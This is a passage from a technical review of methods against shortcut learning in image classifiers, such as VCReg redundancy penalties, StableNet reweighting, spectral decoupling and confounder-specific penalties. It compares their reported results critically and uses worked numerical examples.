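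### VCReg and transfer

VCReg adds the variance and covariance terms of VICReg to the cross-entropy loss. It applies them after every block of layers, so it changes the network's intermediate outputs as well as its embedding. The intermediate outputs usually contain one vector for each location in the image, and VCReg treats every location as a separate sample. Neighbouring locations resemble each other, which can produce extreme covariances, so above a threshold the penalty grows linearly with the covariance instead of quadratically.

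Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a more recent convolutional network (ConvNeXt-T) and a vision transformer (ViT-Base-32) on ImageNet's labels. They then froze each encoder and trained linear readouts on eight other datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of these readouts for each network.

| Network | No penalty | DeCov | WLD-Reg | VCReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.33% | 62.83% | 63.63% | 67.96% |
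| ConvNeXt-T | 72.44% | not tested | not tested | 73.40% |
| ViT-Base-32 | 64.20% | not tested | not tested | 65.19% |

Three datasets account for more than 80% of the ResNet-50's gain. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 70.5% on aircraft models, from 77.1% to 88.0% on flowers and from 43.6% to 54.1% on car models. It rose by only 0.2 to 2.6 points on the other five. ImageNet's labels rarely require a network to tell similar aircraft apart, so one would expect these large gains if VCReg preserves detail that ordinary training discards. However, the ConvNeXt-T gained only 1.3 to 1.6 points on the same three datasets.

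The networks without a penalty came from PyTorch's public collection, so other differences between training runs may have affected the comparison. Those differences probably explain little of VCReg's 5.6-point gain, because the DeCov network, which Zhu and colleagues presumably had to train themselves, scored only half a point more than the downloaded ResNet-50.

### Detail within classes

Zhu and colleagues also tested more directly whether VCReg preserves detail. They used CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. They trained a small ConvNeXt on the superclass labels, then trained a linear readout to identify the original classes. The readout's accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training and 72.9% with VCReg. On five subsets of ImageNet with similar groupings, VCReg improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

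A readout from an embedding that contained only the superclass could identify at most 20% of the balanced test images correctly. Even the ordinary network had therefore kept a lot of detail, and VCReg made more of it accessible. This is a gain in transfer, but it does not show that VCReg recovers a second feature that also predicts the training label, because training on superclass labels did not reward the network for distinguishing the classes within each group.

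Zhu and colleagues also measured neural collapse in ConvNeXt networks trained on ImageNet. Their first measure, the average variance within two classes divided by the squared distance between the class means, is zero after complete collapse. VCReg raised it from 0.28 to 0.56. A rule that assigns each image to the nearest class mean scored 0.99 for the ordinary network and 0.81 for the one with VCReg, which also indicates less collapse. But neither measure shows whether the added variation within a class is useful detail or noise.

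Their third measure, an estimate of the mutual information between images and embeddings, rose from 2.8 to 4.6. The absolute values are hard to believe, because an embedding needs at least 7 bits of information about the class alone to classify 80% of images correctly among 1,000 equally common classes. The estimates may still rank the two networks correctly.

### Why some networks gain more

The size of the embedding may help explain why VCReg's benefit varies so much. After complete collapse, an embedding varies only between class means, which span at most 999 directions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For all 2,048 dimensions of the ResNet-50's embedding to vary without being correlated, the embeddings must also vary within classes, in at least 1,049 further directions.

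The ConvNeXt-T and ViT-Base-32 have only 768 dimensions, so the class means alone could satisfy both terms of the penalty at the last layer. The small ConvNeXt trained on 20 superclasses has 320 dimensions, but its class means span at most 19 directions, so the penalty rules out complete collapse. The large gains occurred in this model, while the other two gained about one point.

This is only suggestive, because the networks and tasks differ in many other ways and VCReg also acts on earlier layers. It does not make collapse the best solution for the ConvNeXt-T either, and VCReg reduced collapse in Zhu and colleagues' ConvNeXt measurements. A better test would vary only the width of the last layer.

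### Which part of VCReg helps

The same reasoning suggests that the variance and covariance terms may work only together. A collapsed embedding can satisfy the variance term by moving the class means further apart, even if many dimensions are duplicates. It can reduce the covariance term by shrinking, as Choi and Rhee saw with DeCov. When both terms apply and the embedding has more dimensions than the class means can span, the encoder has to add variation within classes to satisfy them.

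Zhu and colleagues' experiments cannot confirm this because they tested only positive weights, four for the variance term and five for the covariance term, and never set either to zero. In VICReg, removing the covariance term lowered accuracy by about 11 points, but VICReg has no class labels to keep different images apart, so the result may not apply to classifiers.

Transfer accuracy depends on which layers are penalised. Zhu and colleagues trained another small ConvNeXt on ImageNet and compared four placements of the penalty. When they applied it only to the embedding, readout accuracy averaged 66.4% over six datasets. Applying it after every block raised the average to 69.9%, with an 8.5-point gain on car models. They did not include a network without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether penalising the embedding alone helps transfer.

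Adding VCReg's terms to the intermediate layers of VICReg, which already applies both terms after its final layers, also helped, though by less. Average readout accuracy rose from 56.0% to 57.1%.

VCReg's advantage over DeCov and WLD-Reg may therefore come partly from acting on more layers. Tuning was also unequal. Zhu and colleagues tried 20 combinations of weights for VCReg but took the settings for its rivals from Laakom and colleagues, who had fixed the weights at 0.001 for ImageNet and measured accuracy on ImageNet itself. Cogswell and colleagues had found that the best weight for DeCov differs between datasets, so DeCov might have done better with a weight chosen for transfer.

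To find out what helps, one could train networks with neither term, each term alone, and both, using the same layers and the same amount of tuning. Until someone does this, VCReg's results support the method as a whole but provide little evidence of how much of the gain comes from reducing redundancy.

### The two-moons test again

Zhu and colleagues also repeated Pezeshki and colleagues' two-moons experiment, using a three-layer network. With VCReg, the average decision boundary over ten runs was curved and left wider margins than those from the usual regularisers. They judged it better than the boundary from spectral decoupling, the penalty designed to counter gradient starvation, and concluded that VCReg can reduce this problem.

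This is a more relevant test than transfer, because it examines the original classifier's decisions and both coordinates help to predict the label. But the evidence is a plot of the boundaries, with no test on points where the horizontal coordinate is misleading. The penalty is also easier to satisfy on these data than on the coloured shapes, where redness and squareness are perfectly correlated. Within each crescent, the vertical coordinate rises and then falls, or the reverse, as the horizontal coordinate increases. Covariance mostly does not capture such a relation, so the penalty does little to discourage the network from using both coordinates.

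### When redundancy is useful

Repeated information can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose the label is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and each of four embedding dimensions equals the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one dimension gives the wrong label 15.9% of the time. The sign of the average of all four is wrong only 2.3% of the time, because averaging halves the noise's standard deviation. Any two of the dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, so a redundancy penalty would discourage this embedding.

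The encoder could avoid the penalty without losing accuracy by putting the average in one dimension and differences between the noise terms in the other three. These four dimensions are independent, and the first still identifies the label with an error of 2.3%. But only the first carries information about the label, so if it fails, the classifier can only guess. With the original embedding, the error would rise only to 4.2% after losing any one of the four copies.

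Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that wide networks often store redundant copies of the same features. They kept random groups of units in the last hidden layer, switched off the rest and measured the error without retraining. On CIFAR-10, about 100 of the 512 units could still classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map could reconstruct the whole layer from such a group almost perfectly, and the remaining reconstruction errors were nearly uncorrelated.

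They call these groups clones. As the groups grew, the test error approached that of an average over 20 networks, and the difference shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of units. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces random error at the same rate. Doimo and colleagues propose that extra width improves accuracy because the additional units copy useful features instead of fitting irrelevant ones.

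Test error rose as Doimo and colleagues switched off more units, so the trained networks benefited from having several clones. But the study did not train networks with a redundancy penalty. Such networks might have reached the same accuracy without clones, as the encoder in the four-copy example could. Clones also appeared only in networks that used weight decay and reached zero training error. On ImageNet, even a ResNet-50 with 8,192 units in its last layer misclassified about 8% of the training images, and it did not form clones. The benefit of clones therefore does not conflict with VCReg's transfer results, which mostly come from ImageNet networks. However, the absence of clones on ImageNet makes the premise that classifiers have redundant embeddings less certain there than for smaller datasets.

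An ImageNet embedding looks more redundant on some classification tasks than on others. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear readouts on random subsets of a ResNet-50's embedding dimensions. While keeping at least 90% of the full embedding's accuracy, they could discard 90% of the dimensions for CIFAR-10 or for cat and dog breeds, but only 20% for flowers.

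In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, training with DeCov barely changed this kind of redundancy, but its weight was only 0.0001. This small effect may help explain why DeCov did so little for transfer in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, where its weight was also small. VCReg improved the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points on pet breeds and by 10.9 points on flowers. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but dimensions that carry different information should help most when a readout already depends on nearly all of them.

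## Tests in which the shortcut fails, and how other remedies compare

The strictest test of generalisation keeps the trained head and uses images in which the shortcut is uninformative or points to the wrong class.

The main experiments on redundancy penalties did not include a test in which the shortcut fails. The Clevr-4 test of ADM and the photograph tests of VCReg measured transfer. The digit-pair tests of DeCov and those by Funke and colleagues came closer, but their networks were given labels for both digits.

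### StableNet: weighting images instead of penalising the encoder

In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on StableNet, a method closely related to these penalties. StableNet uses no information about the shortcut. It gives each training image a weight to try to make every pair of embedding dimensions independent, rather than changing the encoder's loss directly.

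Suppose the label is the shape, and the training set has 95 red squares, 95 green triangles, 5 green squares and 5 red triangles. Colour predicts the label 95% of the time. If each common image gets a weight of 0.53 and each exception a weight of 10, all four combinations have the same total weight. Colour and shape are then independent in the weighted data, and a rule based on colour is right only half the time, so cross-entropy favours shape. But the weighting adds noise, and an average over these 200 weighted images is only about as precise as one over 38 equally weighted images.

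StableNet has to find such weights without knowing which features matter. It passes each embedding dimension through five random functions of the form $\sqrt2\cos(\omega x+\phi)$ and computes the weighted covariances between the results for dimensions $i$ and $j$, which form a matrix $\hat\Sigma_{ij;w}$. The weights then minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert \hat\Sigma_{ij;w}\big\rVert_F^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k = n ,$$

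where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The cosines let the measure pick up nonlinear dependence, but only between pairs of dimensions. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the network on the weighted cross-entropy. Since one batch is too small to show how features depend on each other, StableNet also keeps a running summary of earlier embeddings and weights.

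For the misleading test, Zhang and colleagues placed handwritten digits on backgrounds cropped from photographs. During training, most images of a class had backgrounds from the same photograph. At test time, crops of that photograph mostly appeared behind a different class. The table also includes RSC, a method that suppresses the features with the largest gradients during training.

| Training images with their class's main background | Plain network | RSC | StableNet |
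|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 66.1% | 65.1% | 75.5% |

StableNet helped most when the background was most misleading, but even then it recovered only about 30% of the accuracy the plain network had lost. On NICO, a set of photographs tested in unfamiliar contexts, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.8%. It did better there with the cosine functions than with linear correlation alone, which supports ADM's emphasis on nonlinear dependence.

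The theory behind reweighting does not fully cover StableNet. According to *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022), Xu and colleagues proved that regression and two-class classification are stable under shift if the features are mutually independent and some mild conditions hold. StableNet reduces only pairwise dependence, and it does this while the network is still learning the features.

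Reweighting also cannot create a missing combination. The original coloured shapes include no red triangles, so the total weight of red triangles is zero under any weighting. If colour and shape were independent, that total would be proportional to the weight of all red images times the weight of all triangles, so one of those two must also be zero. Removing the red images leaves only triangles, and removing the triangles leaves only red squares. Either way, shape no longer varies, so the network cannot learn it from the weighted data. The digit experiment does not cover this case, because even at 95% it had exceptions to the shortcut.

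### Spectral decoupling

Another approach acts on the scores. Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation*, replace weight decay with a penalty on the squared score $\hat y$:

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\hat y^2 .$$

For a single example, this loss is lowest at the margin $m$ where $\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$, which is about 1.6 when $\lambda = 0.1$. With this loss, a strong feature in one example no longer shrinks the gradient from another in the linearised network.

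The penalty does not help with the (3, 1) inputs, because this loss too depends only on the margin.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST. The network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that identified every digit by its shape would score 75%. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training group and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. Two methods that compare the training groups to find stable features reached 67.1% and 68.7%.

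They argue that the network had learned colour as well as shape. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as after ordinary training, so it still responded to colour. But it was much less confident in those answers, and shape usually outweighed colour when both were present. The redundancy proposal is intended to produce this kind of result, in which an added feature corrects the shortcut without replacing it.

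However, the training data favour colour. If the two training groups are the same size, colour is right 85% of the time overall, and in about 65% of the cases where it conflicts with shape. The score penalty treats positive and negative scores alike, so it does not change which answer has the lower expected loss. With unlimited data, a flexible network that fully minimised the penalised loss would rely on colour, and would score 85% in training and 10% on the test. The actual network scored 70.0% in training, so its success must depend on the limited data or the course of training, and on settings that the researchers chose using the test environment. They chose the settings for the competing methods in the same way, and they describe the result only as a probe of how much control the penalty offers.

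The second test of spectral decoupling used photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, a method that uses gender labels in training, reached 87.78% on the worst group.

This version of the penalty pulls the scores towards nonzero targets, with a separate target and strength for each class, so there are four settings to tune. Different targets can make the network predict "blond" more often, which would improve accuracy on blond men even if the network used no new feature.

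### Duplicated features and reconstruction

Redundancy in the embedding may make the head rely on a shortcut. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5, with the ones on red and the fives on green. Of its 32 embedding dimensions, 26 were more than 90% correlated with colour and 4 were more than 90% correlated with shape. The network's accuracy was 99.9% on images coloured as in training and 59.1% when the colours were random.

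They explain this with the maximum-margin solution. Let each feature equal the label, −1 or +1, plus uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. If the embedding repeats one feature $d$ times and includes another once, the maximum-margin classifier gives all $d+1$ dimensions the same weight, so the repeated feature has $d$ times the influence. With 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, colour gets 87% of the weight. If colour then becomes random, this classifier is wrong whenever colour disagrees with the label, so its accuracy is 50%. With one copy of each feature, its accuracy would be 75%.

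Removing duplicates could therefore make a classifier more robust without adding any feature. This is a better argument for redundancy penalties than the hope that new features will fill the freed dimensions. But a penalty on dependence also affects dimensions that encode different but correlated features. In this example, colour and shape have a correlation of 0.92, so the penalty discourages giving each its own dimension. The encoder could avoid the penalty by outputting their sum and difference, which would let the head use both features, or by outputting colour and something unrelated.

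Addepalli and colleagues instead leave the duplicates in place and change the head. They use a transformation $T$ to reconstruct the embedding $z$ from the class scores $s$, and add the reconstruction error $\lVert z - T(s)\rVert$ to the loss. A score based only on colour gives no information about how shape varies within a class. If the error is measured as the largest over all dimensions, 26 copies of colour count no more than one. They prove that, in the example with $d$ copies, the best head gives the copies the same total weight as the single feature. The proof does not cover another version they used, which adds up the errors and so counts every copy.

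Retraining the head this way raised accuracy on random colours from 59.1% to 64.9%. The correlation of the output with colour fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and its correlation with shape rose from 0.61 to 0.65. A second stage keeps the new head fixed and adjusts the encoder. Addepalli and colleagues warn against applying the penalty to the whole network at once, because the encoder could then output many copies of one simple feature, which are very easy to reconstruct. A redundancy penalty would discourage such copies, so the two penalties might work well together.

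### Models that disagree

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train several models on the same data and penalise them for having similar input gradients. An input gradient measures how much a model's score would change with each pixel, so it can distinguish a model that responds to hue from one that responds to edges, even if both produce identical embeddings of the training data.

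This avoids the main theoretical obstacle for redundancy penalties, but it does not guarantee that any of the models will use shape. One model could use the colour of the object's left half and another the colour of its right half. Someone also has to choose among the models, and Teney and colleagues say that generalising to a new distribution requires information beyond ordinary training examples, such as data from several training environments.

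Later methods also have this requirement, in other forms. Lee and colleagues use a few labels to choose between classifiers that disagree. A follow-up by Teney's group trains diverse linear classifiers on one pretrained encoder. Xu and colleagues train a second classifier to ignore whatever the first one uses. According to Addepalli and colleagues, this approach assumes access to an unbiased network.

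Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, use a single network and find and suppress the features that its lower layers can compute easily, so that its higher layers have to use others. The method needs no labels for the shortcut, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, by 11.4% relative to the baseline. It relies on the shortcut being simpler than the feature that should replace it, and would do harm if the reliable feature were the simpler one and was suppressed instead.

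### Penalties aimed at a known confounder

If the designer knows the shortcut, a penalty can separate it from the task. In February 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared several such methods. All but the adversarial method used embeddings with two numbers for the task and two for the confounder. The adversarial method kept one shared embedding and trained the encoder so that a classifier could not recover the confounder from it.

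In the chest X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The two labels matched in 95% of training images and in 5% of the reversed test images. The other tasks were recognising digits, with line thickness as the confounder, and finding deposits in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder. The table's first three columns give the AUROC on the reversed test, which is the percentage chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing would give 50. The last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at predicting sex from the part of the embedding used for the disease.

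| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76% |
| Adversarial classifier | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69% |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54% |

On the X-rays, distance correlation alone made no clear difference, since its result varied by 9 points between training runs. The reason is that the penalty had removed little of the information about sex, as the last column shows. Disease and sex had a correlation of 0.9 in training, so making the two parts independent conflicted with predicting both labels well. Rebalancing removes this conflict by using the labels to show the network rare combinations more often. StableNet attempts the same thing without labels. Rebalancing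 accounted for nearly all the improvement on the X-rays.

The mutual-information penalty succeeded without rebalancing, so not every penalty of this kind shares the weakness of distance correlation. Like ADM, it trains an auxiliary network against the encoder. But it was slow, taking 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 14 for distance correlation and 2 for rebalancing. On the digits, the methods helped substantially only when the training correlation was very strong.

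*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, an earlier study by the same group (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), found a similar order. The mutual-information penalty lowered AUROC from 98.5 to 93.8 on X-rays that kept the training correlation, as one would expect when a network gives up a useful shortcut. Müller and colleagues call the need for confounder labels a key limitation.

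Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (September 2026), replace those labels with artificial ones. They train a texture-penalised prototype network on images that they either leave unchanged or alter with blur, speckle noise or a colour change. A side branch is trained to identify which change, if any, was made, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. The classifier compares regions of the image with learned examples of each class, called prototypes.

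They tested it on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

| Network | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-50 with the texture penalty | 19.1% | 48.2% |
| Prototypes without the penalty | 16.2% | 62.8% |
| Prototypes with the penalty | 29.8% | 29.7% |

The second row shows that the penalty made the network follow texture less often without increasing the number of shapes it recognised, which could happen with any method of this kind. The usual shape-bias score would still have risen, from 26% to 28%, because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. Even the full method gave such answers for about 40% of the images. The penalty's contribution is also uncertain, because the version without it kept the encoder frozen, while the full version trained the encoder for another 30 passes.

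Labels for the shortcut can also help after training. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues expand the embedding into a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and switch off the 1% that correlate most with the shortcut. They then convert the result back into an embedding for the original head. For a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions with coloured patches, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% using 25 labelled images per group. Last-layer retraining reached 20.6% with the same labels and needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. But with an AlexNet on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining did better, at 58.4% compared with 41.2%.

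### What the extra information buys

These tests differ too much for a ranking, but the size of the gain tends to go with the amount of outside information.

| Remedy and test | Information beyond class labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableNet, digits on photographs | None in training | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| Reconstruction, coloured digits | None in training | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Spectral decoupling, Colored MNIST | Test environment, for tuning | 23.7% | 68.4% |
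| Mutual information, chest X-rays | Sex of every training patient | 46 | 85 |
| Unit switching, skin lesions | 25 labelled images per group | 33.5% | 74.9% |
| Texture penalty with prototypes | Knowledge that texture misleads | 19.1% | 29.8% |

The methods that used only class labels gained less than 10 points. A redundancy penalty belongs in this group if its designer also chooses its strength without using the shifted data.

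### Regularisers that strengthen the shortcut

A general-purpose penalty can also make the problem worse. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties on the weights of a linear model. Like redundancy penalties, these are applied without information about which feature is the shortcut.

Suppose the target is $U_1 + U_2$, the sum of two independent causes, and a shortcut $S$ nearly equals that sum in training. Using the causes takes two weights of 1 and using the shortcut takes only one, so a penalty on absolute weights (L1) favours the shortcut. A small penalty on squared weights (L2) puts a weight of about 2/3 on the shortcut and 1/3 on each cause. Without a penalty and with enough data, the shortcut would get almost no weight, because the causes predict the target exactly.

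Hong and colleagues state as a general result that L2 penalties do not increase the shortcut's weight, but this example is an exception. In their simulations, L1 and L2 penalties both increased reliance on a shortcut that correlated with unmeasured causes. On a language task, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also harmed prediction.

A redundancy penalty would discourage an encoder from keeping $U_1$, $U_2$ and $S$ together. But the penalty is equally low whether the encoder keeps $U_1$ and $U_2$ or $S$ and $U_1 - U_2$, so it does not push the encoder to drop the shortcut.

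### When the added features do harm

The proposal assumes that additional features do no harm. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail even for features unrelated to the label.

In their model, core features point in opposite directions for the two classes, while background features have the same distribution in both. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. During training, many of these units come to respond mainly to one class. In a linear network, the two classes push a unit's background weight in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out. But a rectified unit learns only from examples that activate it. If it is active for 90% of one class and 10% of the other, most of the push comes from the first class, and its background weight grows.

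Combining core and background features in one unit does little harm while the background stays the same. Suppose a unit gives a weight of 1 to both a core feature and a background feature, and each feature equals 0.5, so the unit outputs 1. If the background feature changes to −0.5, the output drops to 0, and the unchanged core feature no longer reaches the head. Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks reach almost zero loss on data like the training data but keep a substantial loss after the background shifts. Linear networks avoid the problem.

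They also trained new networks to copy the embeddings of CLIP, a network pretrained on a diverse set of images and captions. The copies were about as accurate as CLIP on ordinary test images, but under shifts based on ImageNet they kept only about half of CLIP's advantage over standard networks. They did even worse on two other datasets. Matching a good embedding on the training images therefore does not ensure a good embedding elsewhere. The evidence that contamination causes this gap is less direct and comes mainly from heat maps and unit activity.

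Redundancy penalties risk filling an embedding with label-independent attributes, as ADM did with colour and texture on Clevr-4. A change in such an attribute does no harm if the attribute has its own dimension and the head ignores it, but can cause errors if the attribute shares rectified units with features that the head needs. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that varied pretraining helps by making unrelated features linear rather than by removing them. A redundancy penalty might have a similar effect, but making dimensions independent does not guarantee it, because independent dimensions can still mix attributes.

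Extra features should help when they predict the label both before and after the shift, and their errors are unrelated to the shortcut's. Suppose a shortcut is right in 95% of training images and each extra feature in 80%, with independent errors within each class. The best classifier for the training data weights each feature by its log-odds of being right, about 2.94 for the shortcut and 1.39 for each extra feature. When the shortcut is wrong, one extra feature cannot outweigh it. Three outweigh it only if all are right, which happens 51% of the time. With five, the classifier is right 74% of the time.

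If the shortcut has no exceptions in training, its log-odds are infinite and no number of imperfect features can outweigh it. Extra features also fail to help if they change along with the shortcut. If a network recognises cows by grass, also learning fences and blue sky won't help it recognise a cow on a beach, because a beach has neither grass nor fences, and the sky is blue over both beach and pasture.
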